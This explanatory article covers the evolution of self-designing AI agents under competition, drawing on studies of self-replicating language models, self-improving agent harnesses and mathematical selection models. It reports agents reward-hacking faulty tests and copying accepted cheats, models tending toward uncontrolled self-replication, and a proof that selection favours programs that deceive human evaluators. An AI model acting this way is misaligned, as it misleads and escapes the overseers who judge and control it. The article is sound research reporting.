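# Self-directed evolution of AI and other digital agents under competition

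## What self-directed evolution of machines means

Self-directed evolution is evolution in which agents design, test and choose the variants that succeed them. These agents are digital. They include AI systems and, if the technology ever arrives, simulated human brains, which a computer could copy like any other file. An animal has almost no influence over the genes of its young, but a program that can read and rewrite its own code could design several candidates for its next version, test them and keep the one that performs best. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call the same process agent-directed evolution.

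Each agent in a population can design its successor carefully without controlling what the population becomes, because that also depends on which successors multiply. If many such agents compete for computing power, money or energy, their world may come to consist mostly of whatever multiplies well, whether or not anyone wanted that. Philosophers, economists and biologists disagree about how likely this is, what could stop it, and whether the result would be worth having.

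### Variation, inheritance and selection

Evolution by natural selection requires three things, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), some must leave more offspring than others because of those differences (selection), and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in the traits responsible (inheritance). Boudry and Friederich use this list in *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophical study of natural selection and AI.

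In a simple example, a computer's memory has room for 1,000 programs that only copy themselves. In every round, each program makes ten copies, then the computer erases the old programs and keeps 1,000 of the new copies at random. A copying error then shortens one program, so it makes eleven copies per round, and its copies inherit the shorter code. Ignoring chance, the ratio of quick programs to slow ones grows by 10% every round. It starts at 1 to 999 and passes one to one at about the 73rd round. By the 145th, only about one program in a thousand is slow, even though nobody wrote the quick program or chose it over the others.

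The takeover fails if any one condition is missing. If copying were perfect from the start, the quick program would never appear. If the quick program's copies were as slow as the rest, its lead would last only one round. And if shorter code did not affect the number of copies, the quick program's share of the memory would rise and fall by chance.

Boudry and Friederich call natural selection substrate-neutral because it can be described, as in the example, without reference to genes, cells or bodies. Inheritance needs only a stored description that something copies, such as DNA. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could, in principle, build a copy of itself from a description it carried. Random changes to that description would act as mutations. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a change that damages the copying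 machinery produces a machine that can't reproduce, while a change to some additional part passes to all the machine's descendants.

Researchers have also run the process on real computers. *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin, 1990) describes a simulation called VENUS, which grew out of a game in which hackers' programs compete for a computer's memory. The programs in VENUS could mutate, and each region of memory received a steady supply of the "resources" that programs there needed to run. Where resources were plentiful, simple self-copying programs emerged that no one had written, but they did not develop much further. Random changes nearly always break ordinary software, which is also why the computer viruses of the time copied themselves very well but hardly evolved, except when human programmers improved them. Software that copies itself easily therefore rarely varies in useful ways,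 at least while the variation is random.

### Darwinian, Lamarckian and self-directed evolution

In Darwinian evolution, variation depends on accidents. A giraffe born with a slightly longer neck feeds better and leaves more young, which inherit the longer neck. Whatever it acquires during its life, such as strong muscles or knowledge of where the good trees are, does not enter its genes.

The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly believed that a giraffe which stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. Farmer and Belin point out that human culture does work this way, since people teach their children what they have learned. They estimate that perhaps fifty thousand years passed between the emergence of language and the Moon landings, which is very little by the standards of biological evolution. Trained AI systems resemble culture more than biological organisms in this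 respect, because a copy of a trained network has everything the original learned in training.

Self-directed evolution adds design to the inheritance of learned traits. In Farmer and Belin's version of the giraffe story, the giraffe realises that longer necks would be useful to its offspring and does the genetic engineering itself. They count this as Lamarckian in a broad sense. Lo and Zhao treat self-directed and Lamarckian evolution as separate, which is useful because an agent can pass on what it has learned without comparing alternatives. In their model, a self-directed agent generates several variants of itself, an evaluator picks the best, and the agent carries that one forward to learn further. The agent also decides how many variants to try, which gives it some control over the pace of its own evolution. When learning is effective enough, self-directed evolution adapts fastest in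 the model and Darwinian evolution slowest.

Selection continues in all of these cases. Suppose the programs in the example above become able to redesign themselves. One lineage (a program together with all its descendants) uses its computing time to prove theorems, and another uses it to copy itself faster. Both produce the successors they intended, but after enough rounds the fast copiers still fill the memory. Foresight changes where variants come from and how often they work, but it does not by itself change what determines which ones become common.

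Boudry and Friederich would put more weight on foresight than this. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the textbook cases, it proceeds by many small changes, and individuals inherit only from their parents. Engineers can instead redesign a system from scratch or borrow an improvement from an unrelated one, and self-improving AI systems might do the same. Lineages then mix, and natural selection "loses traction". The more intelligent planning there is in the process, the less reason they see to expect the selfishness that blind selection tends to produce in animals. This is a good reason not to infer the character of future machines from that of animals. It is a weaker reason to think competition would stop mattering, since a design that everyone borrows because it works better than the alternatives has still spread through competition.

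The categories can also overlap in a single system. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, published by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in April 2026, summarises work by biologists and an AI researcher who expect evolving AI systems to undergo Darwinian selection while also inheriting acquired traits and improving themselves by design.

### Early versions of the idea

The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published a pseudonymous letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped plants and animals, and that machines would depend on people to reproduce until they developed reproductive organs of their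 own. Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* follows the theme into fiction, including a 1929 story by S. Fowler Wright in which machines design their own offspring.

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would eventually manage their own maintenance, reproduction and self-improvement, and that culture would then evolve without human biology. Farmer and Belin, a physicist and a lawyer, described more specifically how machines could gain control of their own evolution. People would first modify the "genomes" of artificial organisms for commercial purposes, as they already revise the blueprints of cars. As the organisms grew more intelligent, they could take control of their own genomes, and evolution would speed up enormously. Lo and Zhao credit them with foreseeing the shift that their own model describes.

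### What an evolutionary future is

This process may lead to a future that nobody chose. Guive Assadi, a researcher on AI governance, coined the term "evolutionary future" for this case. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines it as a future in which competition among states or other actors pushes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". The resulting world must differ significantly and persistently from the one the dominant actors would have brought about if they had been able to choose its course before the competition began.

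Some futures that look similar fall outside the definition. A compromise that leaves everybody somewhat dissatisfied still counts as chosen if the dominant actors would have accepted it. Competition alone does not make a future evolutionary either, because a society may deliberately set up markets or elections in which rivalry serves an intended purpose.

Assadi's definition is deliberately not a moral one. An evolutionary future could turn out well. What marks it out is how it came about.

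Assadi's main historical case is the rise of agriculture. Farming yields more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone lived by agriculture. Yet early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the foragers they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since no one chose it. Stone Age people could not refuse agriculture because they had no way to coordinate across continents.

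Assadi offers this as a plausible reading of the evidence on how farming spread, and the exceptions fit it. On some remote islands, perhaps including the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, foraging survived as long as farmers lacked the ships to get there. The spread of farming also resembles self-directed evolution in that early farmers deliberately chose what to plant and which animals to keep, presumably for sensible reasons, but no village chose the overall result of these decisions.

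According to Assadi, competition could settle the future in two ways. If technology one day stops advancing, whatever practices are most competitive at that point may stay dominant indefinitely. Or competition may change what the actors value, so that a later generation that gains the power to choose will do so with values competition has already altered. Digital minds make this second possibility more pressing because they may be easy to copy and modify. Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack could in principle keep the future a matter of choice.

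### Likely and desirable are separate questions

People often confuse two questions about competition among self-designing agents. The first is whether it will produce an evolutionary future. This is a causal question, and the answer depends on how the agents copy themselves, who controls the copying, and what they compete for. The second is whether that future would be good, which is a question about value.

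In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) thinks the evidence supports agnosticism about whether evolution will keep producing things we value. Evolution has led from single cells to minds, and culture has since added science and longer lives. Bostrom calls the belief that evolution can be trusted to continue in this direction the Panglossian view, and he gives two replies to it. First, the past record may owe a lot to luck. If life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success, because the other planets would have no observers. Second, even if the rise of intelligence was close to inevitable, the conditions that made evolution produce things we value may not last.

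Farming is a counterexample to the inference that people will prevent an outcome because they would hate it. It is also unsafe to assume that a future nobody chose must be bad. Today's world is largely the product of evolutionary processes, and it contains many good things. Assadi treats fitness and moral worth as different properties that may be correlated, though it would be strange to assume they are perfectly so.

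Writers have combined the two answers in different ways. Farmer and Belin thought that economic incentives made artificial life unavoidable, but left open whether it would be a terrible disaster or humanity's most beautiful creation. In his letter, Butler treated the supremacy of machines as certain and predicted that they would look after us kindly, as we do our horses and dogs, but still called for the immediate destruction of every machine.

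A 2026 dispute is instead about how likely uncontrolled evolution of AI is, since both sides agree that it would be bad. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Maarten Boudry answered that they had overstated how close the danger was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note that he shares their view that the threat would be grave, but they still want regulation now, mainly because the possible loss is so large. They argue that when the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of human society, policy should prepare for the worst case in that range, even though nobody can date it with confidence.

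## How far today's AI systems copy, inherit and redesign themselves

How soon AI could begin to evolve depends partly on what existing systems can do. Copying themselves is easiest. Inheritance with useful variation is harder, and so far they can redesign only some of the software that makes them up.

### Copying

Self-copying programs have evolved inside computers since the early 1990s. In Tierra, built by the ecologist Thomas Ray, and later in Avida, small programs competed for memory and processor time, and copying errors introduced variation. Ordinary software tends to break when it is changed at random, so the designers used special instruction sets in which a changed program often still runs. Parasites soon appeared in Tierra. They were too short to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code.

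Everything a language model has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights are stored as a file, so the model is easy to copy. A developer can turn it into an agent that acts on computers by connecting it to tools such as a command line. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* and found that over half tended towards uncontrolled self-replication under operational pressure, although results varied widely between models.

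A model does not evolve by copying its own file, because the copy is exact. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) therefore looks for ways a language model could reproduce with heritable differences.

### Inheritance with errors

Hintze, an artificial-life researcher, borrowed von Neumann's idea of a description that a machine uses twice, once as building instructions and once as something to copy. In Hintze's system, the description is a text of about 1,800 characters called the genome. An environment called the box runs the genome as a program, which builds a small language model and trains it on the same text until the model has nearly memorised it. The box then prompts the model with the phrase "Let there be life!", and the model writes out the genome from memory, one character at a time. Whatever it writes becomes the next generation's genome, including any errors. These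 errors are the mutations, and they occur because the model picks each character at random, using probabilities it learned in training. The box never inspects or edits a genome.

The first genome reproduced for three generations. In each generation the model wrote 20 offspring, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The rest failed, because almost any misprint in program code breaks it. One mutant saved its model under a garbled file name that the box did not check. To test whether harmless mutations are inherited, Hintze added about a thousand characters of comments, which the model copies but the computer never executes. In one offspring the word "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of its children carried the misprint.

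Selection worked too. Hintze built a deliberately poor copier, only about 5.5% of whose offspring were exact copies, and let a population of 100 compete for 16 generations. Each member had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. It paid for its own training first, and the rest bought offspring at one trillion operations each. The number of offspring was therefore

k = ⌊(B − C) / R⌋

where B is the budget, C the cost of training, R the price of one offspring, and the brackets mean rounding down. The ancestor's training cost 15.6 trillion operations, which left enough for 24 offspring, and two of them were exact copies. Then a mutation widened the network. Training became dearer, at 18.5 trillion, so the mutant could afford only 21 offspring, but 12 of those were exact. A second mutation made the network learn in larger steps, which cut the cost to 14.5 trillion. Its carrier had 25 offspring,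 21 of them exact. By the last generation all 88 working members of the population descended from this line, and on average 92% of their offspring were exact copies.

In an earlier trial, Hintze rewarded only fast copying. A mutant that barely trained its model copied very fast and took 99 of the 100 parent places in the seventeenth generation. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later. A measure of fitness that counts offspring therefore has to exclude sterile ones.

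### What adapts and what drifts

A genome can also carry material that has nothing to do with copying. Hintze followed three single lineages, in which one chosen child replaced its parent at every step, and gave each different material to carry. One carried a short story by Ambrose Bierce, which no part of the program read. Another carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, and its model could recite them when the box prompted it. In both, fitness depended only on accurate and efficient copying. The third carried 64 letters that controlled a player in a simple game, and its fitness was the game score alone.

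The player had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. It had a blind spot between its sensors, so it could not tell them apart at a single glance and had to remember what it had seen. It began by handling 47.5% of the blocks correctly, about the same as with random letters. Within 8 steps it beat the best possible player without memory, which scores 77.5%, and at step 107 it handled every block correctly. It improved this quickly because the genome trained each model to predict those 64 letters with slight uncertainty. A typical offspring changed about four of them and kept the copying code the same.

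Traits that did not affect selection decayed. The story lineage made copying more than 20,000 times more efficient, partly by discarding an unneeded component of the network, but its story shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282 and lost its title. In the second lineage, 26 of the 100 facts picked up misprints within 300 steps, and the model could then answer only 84 of the questions. Even the game-playing lineage deteriorated outside the game. An early mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, which did not matter because copying efficiency did not count towards fitness in that lineage. Later, the code that varied the 64 letters damaged itself and could no longer write three of the twelve letters it was supposed to choose from.

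These are very small models and one lineage of each kind, so the rates are weak evidence about larger systems. The mechanism is more general. If copying is inexact and a trait does not affect how many successors an agent leaves, nothing in the process preserves that trait, even if the designer cared about it.

### Why a perfect copier stops evolving

Exact copying would prevent this decay, but it would also prevent adaptation. Hintze tested this trade-off with a replicator that passes on its weights directly. The model writes a program that copies its weights and changes a few of them at random, and the altered weights then determine what program the next model writes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The populations could adapt to the same block-catching game, but their average performance rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. Most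 weight changes that had any effect damaged the copying program, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out.

Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, the model had added two characters that turned the line responsible for mutation into a comment, which the computer skips. If a tenth of a mutating program's children are duds, a rival that never mutates avoids those losses and gains about 11% on it in every generation. Once the rival has taken over, every member of the population is identical, so selection can no longer act because there is no variation, the first of Lewontin's conditions.

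Living things also evolve towards fewer mutations, but they never reach zero, whereas a language model can. For living things, accurate copying takes resources, and once mutations are rare enough, chance outweighs the small benefit of reducing them further. Hintze tried to rule out perfect copying by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, and all 80 populations under this rule died out. Hintze therefore thinks that Darwinian evolution in such replicators may limit itself. This is reassuring about blind mutation, but less so about agents that change themselves on purpose, since they would not have to produce many broken offspring to get a few good ones.

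Another obstacle for a full-sized language model is that its genome cannot hold what the model has learned. Hintze took one of the smallest commercial models, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights, and used text it generated to train a child model that started from random weights. After training on about two billion tokens (word fragments), which took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, most of the genomes the child produced for its own offspring worked, and many were exact. But on standard tests, the child beat guessing by only about a third of its parent's margin. Even this method cannot yet produce a population of good copies. It would take less computation to copy the weights exactly and then train the copy further on a collection of texts that the lineage also inherits and varies. Hintze did not test this, and would call it Lamarckian self-modification.

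### Behaviour that spreads without copying

Traits can also spread through a population without reproduction, as techniques do among people. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the spread of cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty, so correct code failed. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or violate its instructions by writing code solely to pass the faulty test. Researchers call this last option reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

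In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Removing the label reduced copying but did not stop it. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a method. A rejected one gives no permission but still shows them code that passes the test.

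Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. In the networks where honest agents kept quiet, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. In the networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheats was 12% after three rounds.

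Evolution depends on habits lasting, and this one did to some extent within a single conversation. When Vaid moved agents on to a second problem and cleared the record, the cheating rate was 70% among those who had encountered an accepted cheat on the first problem and 32% among those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The models' weights never changed, so the habit came mostly from the text in their context.

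The weights a model got from training still mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A learned habit could last much longer if developers trained later models on work that a team of agents had accepted, because those models could then inherit an acquired trait. Vaid's experiments show how such a trait might become common before that training, but they do not include the training itself.

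### Redesign by trial

Misprints and imitation need no planning, but the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in the 2000s, would plan every change. It rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to a real AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the self-rewriting but replaced proof with testing. The system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps.

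1. It picks a parent from an archive of working agents. High scorers have better odds, as do agents with few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The result is a child.
3. The system tests the child on coding problems, beginning with ten and adding more if it does well.
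4. If the child still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves finer editing tools and had learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

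Progress soon slowed in a comparison where the original agent did all the rewriting, so it helped that improved agents made the later changes. Progress also suffered in a second comparison, where the system kept only the latest version instead of an archive of earlier ones. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two children that scored below their parents, and such dips are harder to recover from without an archive. Biological evolution has no equivalent of this archive, since an extinct ancestor cannot return to have more offspring.

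The improvements were in the harness (the prompts, tools and procedures around a language model), while the model itself stayed the same. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both harnesses, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agents also could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The researchers ran everything in isolation and deployed none of the results.

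Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied a similar method to an agent that does AI research. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves pieces of code on a fixed budget, guided by scores it can see. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness, and the system grades each new version by its average score on data the research agent never saw. The system keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far, and each new rewrite starts from the best version.

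Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that the company Weco AI had developed by hand over two years. On four outside benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the human-built one. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the loop succeeded more than once, though accepting as many as seven may have been luck.

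Reward hacking declined although nobody had selected against it directly. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the gain survived when the code ran inside a larger program. The gain did not survive in 55% of cases for the first agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-built agent. The hidden grade probably did select for something close to honesty, because a solution that merely looks good on visible scores tends to do badly on hidden ones. That would reconcile the result with Hintze's finding that unselected traits decay. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which of the rewrites caused the decline.

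The final agent is also hard to understand, like an evolved organism. Some of its parts may be left over from earlier steps and do nothing useful. One added rule, meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions that scored high by luck, never changed any of its choices in the test runs.

AIDE² is less recursive than its name suggests. In the main run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting of the agent being improved. To test whether improved agents are better at making further improvements, Srikanth and colleagues later put an evolved agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built one, with three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The evolved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, but three runs were too few to be sure. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence that better agents make better improvements, but AIDE² neither confirms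 nor refutes this.

Other systems keep fewer of their parts fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by the productivity of their whole line of descendants, so an agent that performs poorly can still be kept if its descendants do well. Lo and Zhao, who model how fast such processes adapt, treat the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² as steps towards agent-directed evolution.

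### AI's share in building AI

A harness is a small part of an AI system. AI systems would redesign themselves much more deeply if they also did the research that produces new weights, and at the leading companies they now do some of it. Benchmarks give only indirect evidence of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models reproduced about 20% of the research results in a test called CORE-Bench in 2024, and nearly all of them fifteen months later. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that such scores may not reflect how much research AI has automated in practice, and propose measuring that directly.

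Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

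METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined non-public data at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Its main finding, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Readers cannot retrace how METR reached this result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up.

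In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

A model that leads a quarter of the work on its successors is a source of variation, and a far more skilful one than random genetic mutation. But a company can let AI design ten candidate successors and still choose for itself which one to release and how many copies to run.

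### Selection outside the laboratory

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², researchers wrote the test that determined which variants survived. Müller and colleagues liken this kind of arrangement to breeding. Hintze's population of 100 models came closer to natural selection, because no one picked the winners and the outcome depended on the models' own copying. But the models ran in a sealed environment on a budget set by a researcher. Their ancestor had about 27,000 weights, less than 1/20,000 as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

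No recorded case yet shows that inherited differences determine which deployed lineages persist when humans aren't choosing among them. A convincing case might involve two families of agents running on ordinary servers, one of which steadily takes computing power from the other. Investigators would have to trace that family's success to an inherited trait and rule out that developers or customers had favoured the trait.

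## The mathematics of selection when agents design their successors

Researchers have no recorded case of uncontrolled selection among AI lineages, so they study the process with mathematical models. Two recent models adapt older evolutionary theory to programs that design their own successors.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, published his equation in 1970. It describes how the average of any measurable trait changes from one generation to the next:

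Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait, z̄ is its average over the population, and w is relative fitness, the number of successors an individual leaves divided by the population's average. The first term on the right is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors, and negative when they leave fewer. The second term is the average difference in the trait between parents and their successors, with more weight on parents that leave more successors. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

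The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is always true but cannot predict the next generation by itself. Prediction also requires knowing how many successors each individual will leave and how those successors will differ from it. According to Gardner, the equation is valuable because it defines selection in general terms. The definition can therefore apply to populations that are not alive.

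The statistician Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, covers a special case. Let the trait be fitness itself, and let offspring be exactly like their parents, so that the transmission term is zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which leaves

Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄

where f is fitness and f̄ is its average. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls, and it keeps rising until every member of the population is equally fit. Many people took the theorem to mean that average fitness always rises, but that is only certain while the transmission term is zero.

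Suppose half of a population has fitness 1.0 and half has 1.1, so 200 parents leave 210 offspring. Average fitness is 1.050 and the variance in fitness is 0.0025. By Fisher's theorem, the average rises by 0.0025 / 1.050, or about 0.0024, to 1.052. Counting the offspring gives the same answer, since 110 of the 210 belong to the fitter type.

Although the increase is only 0.2%, the ratio of fitter to less fit individuals grows by 10% each generation. A type with this advantage goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 97 generations. That would take about 2,400 years for an animal with 25-year generations, and a little over three months for a program that copies itself once a day.

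Copying errors can reverse the result. If the fitter type's offspring are on average 0.01 less fit than their parents, the transmission term is about −0.005. Average fitness then falls to 1.047, even though selection still favours the fitter type.

Design can make the same term large and positive. If every program designs successors 0.05 fitter than itself, transmission adds 0.05 to average fitness, about twenty times as much as selection does. This supports Boudry and Friederich's emphasis on planning. But the two types now have fitness 1.05 and 1.15, so the fitter one still gains nearly 10% on the other each generation and takes over.

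When copying is very inexact, the fittest type may lose. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, illustrates this with a landscape in which height stands for fitness. Offspring born on a tall, narrow peak soon slip down its sides through mutation, while those on a low, broad peak mostly stay near the top. If one trait varies and the peak is bell-shaped, a population settled on it grows in each generation by the factor

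λ = f_max × √(2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))

where f_max is the height of the peak and ν is the square of the typical mutation's size relative to the peak's width. A peak of height 1.5 that is only as wide as a typical mutation gives 0.93. A peak of height 1.0 that is ten times as wide as a typical mutation gives 0.95, so the population on the lower peak wins. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

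### Harris's tree of designs

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, thinks self-designing AI needs a different model from biological evolution. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, so a biological population can settle into a stable mixture of types. An AI could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it, and its descendants would be very unlikely to return to an earlier design. The number of different programs that fit into a terabyte of memory has more than 2.4 trillion digits. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as a tree that branches forever, in which each program is a point and branches lead only from a program to the successors it might design.

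People decide how much computing power each program's successors get, and in the model this amount is the program's fitness. They might base it on how well the program does a job, or on their own impression after talking to it. Each generation then follows from the last by the rule

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, fₘ is its fitness, and Qₙₘ is the probability that it designs program n. People control f but not Q, because what a program designs depends on its code.

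Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If a single AI designs a successor half as fit as itself, and each successor does the same, fitness falls towards zero because people never have an alternative to choose. The same can happen in a larger population, since selection can only favour designs that some program has produced. Harris grants that it seems odd for an AI to keep designing worse successors. A temporary fall is more plausible, because a poor design can be a step towards a good one, as happened twice in the line that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

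A program's current fitness is therefore a poor guide to whether it will have descendants in the distant future. Harris uses the lineage exponent instead, which measures how fast a program's whole line of descendants grows in the long run. If f̄₀, f̄₁, f̄₂ and so on are the lineage's average fitness in successive generations, the exponent is the value that their geometric mean approaches:

g = lim (f̄₀ × f̄₁ × … × f̄ₛ₋₁)^(1/s) as s → ∞

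Suppose that program A has fitness 3 and all its descendants have fitness 1.1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.2. Judged by current fitness, A is better, and after one generation its lineage is three times the size of B's. But because B's descendants are fitter, its lineage gains about 9% on A's in every later generation, overtakes it after 13 of them, and eventually makes up almost the whole population.

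Harris proves that, in general, a lineage takes over if its exponent is higher than that of the rest of the population. Where fitness swings over ever longer periods, the limit does not exist, and Harris compares upper and lower bounds instead. A descendant's exponent cannot be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. Over time, designs that have lost some of the original program's potential drop out of the population, however fit they may be for a while.

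In one of Harris's examples, every program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor, and each change in fitness is half as large as the one before. Fitness starts at 1 and rises or falls by 0.5 in the first step, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third. Only the line that takes the better step every time survives, and its fitness approaches 2. A program with one worse step in its ancestry cannot catch up, because the remaining steps are too small.

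### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris then looks for conditions that would make fitness rise reliably. One is that every program has at least some fixed probability η of designing a successor no less fit than itself. A program could meet this condition by sometimes proposing itself. The condition guarantees only that the long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least η × f*, where f* is the upper limit of the fitness that designs can reach. With η = 0.1 and f* = 2, that lower bound is 0.2, and average fitness may keep rising and falling forever.

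Under a stronger condition, η-locking, every program produces a locked copy with probability at least η. This copy is as fit as the original and produces only locked copies. If f* is finite, average fitness then converges to f*, and almost every program ends up with fitness close to f*.

The proof compares growth rates. Let η = 0.1 and f* = 2, and consider the locked copies with fitness above 1.9. They lose no offspring to failed designs, so they grow by a factor of more than 1.9 in each generation. Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less grow by a factor of at most 1.9. An unlocked program with higher fitness passes at least a tenth of its offspring to the locked group, so it contributes a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the rest of the population. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same argument works for any other value just below 2.

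As a result, almost all of the population ends up being programs that have stopped redesigning themselves. Hintze's replicators reached a similar state when they switched off their own mutations, but their performance was still far from the best possible. Harris's population reaches the maximum because a shrinking share of unlocked programs keeps exploring forever. This can happen only because the model treats the population as infinitely divisible. In a real population of a million programs, a share of one in a billion would be zero programs, so the search could end early.

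The result also fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may then be so much fitter than all earlier ones that their locked copies make up a negligible share of the population, while most of its own offspring have zero fitness. In one of Harris's constructions, if a tenth of the offspring are locked copies and another tenth continue the main line, about 80% of the population can have zero fitness at any time while average fitness grows without bound. A finite supply of computers does not rule this out, because a program's share of them depends on its fitness relative to the others.

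### How selection can favour deception

High fitness benefits people only if fitter programs are also more useful. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, the share of low-fitness programs shrinks toward zero, and expected usefulness approaches its level at f*, as long as usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness. Rare failures still matter if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, because one program in a million is a thousand programs in a population of a billion.

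A poor match is more dangerous. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had already argued, without a formal model of this kind, that competition would favour harmful traits in AI. Harris proves a narrower result about one such trait, deceiving human evaluators.

Suppose people hand out computing power according to how useful a program seems. A program's fitness is then its real usefulness plus whatever it gains by misleading them. An honest program with usefulness 1.0 has fitness 1.0. A deceptive program with usefulness 0.95 that gains 0.20 by deception has fitness 1.15, so it goes from 1% of the population to 99% in 66 generations. Average usefulness falls from about 1.0 to about 0.95 over that time, although to the evaluators it seems to rise to about 1.15.

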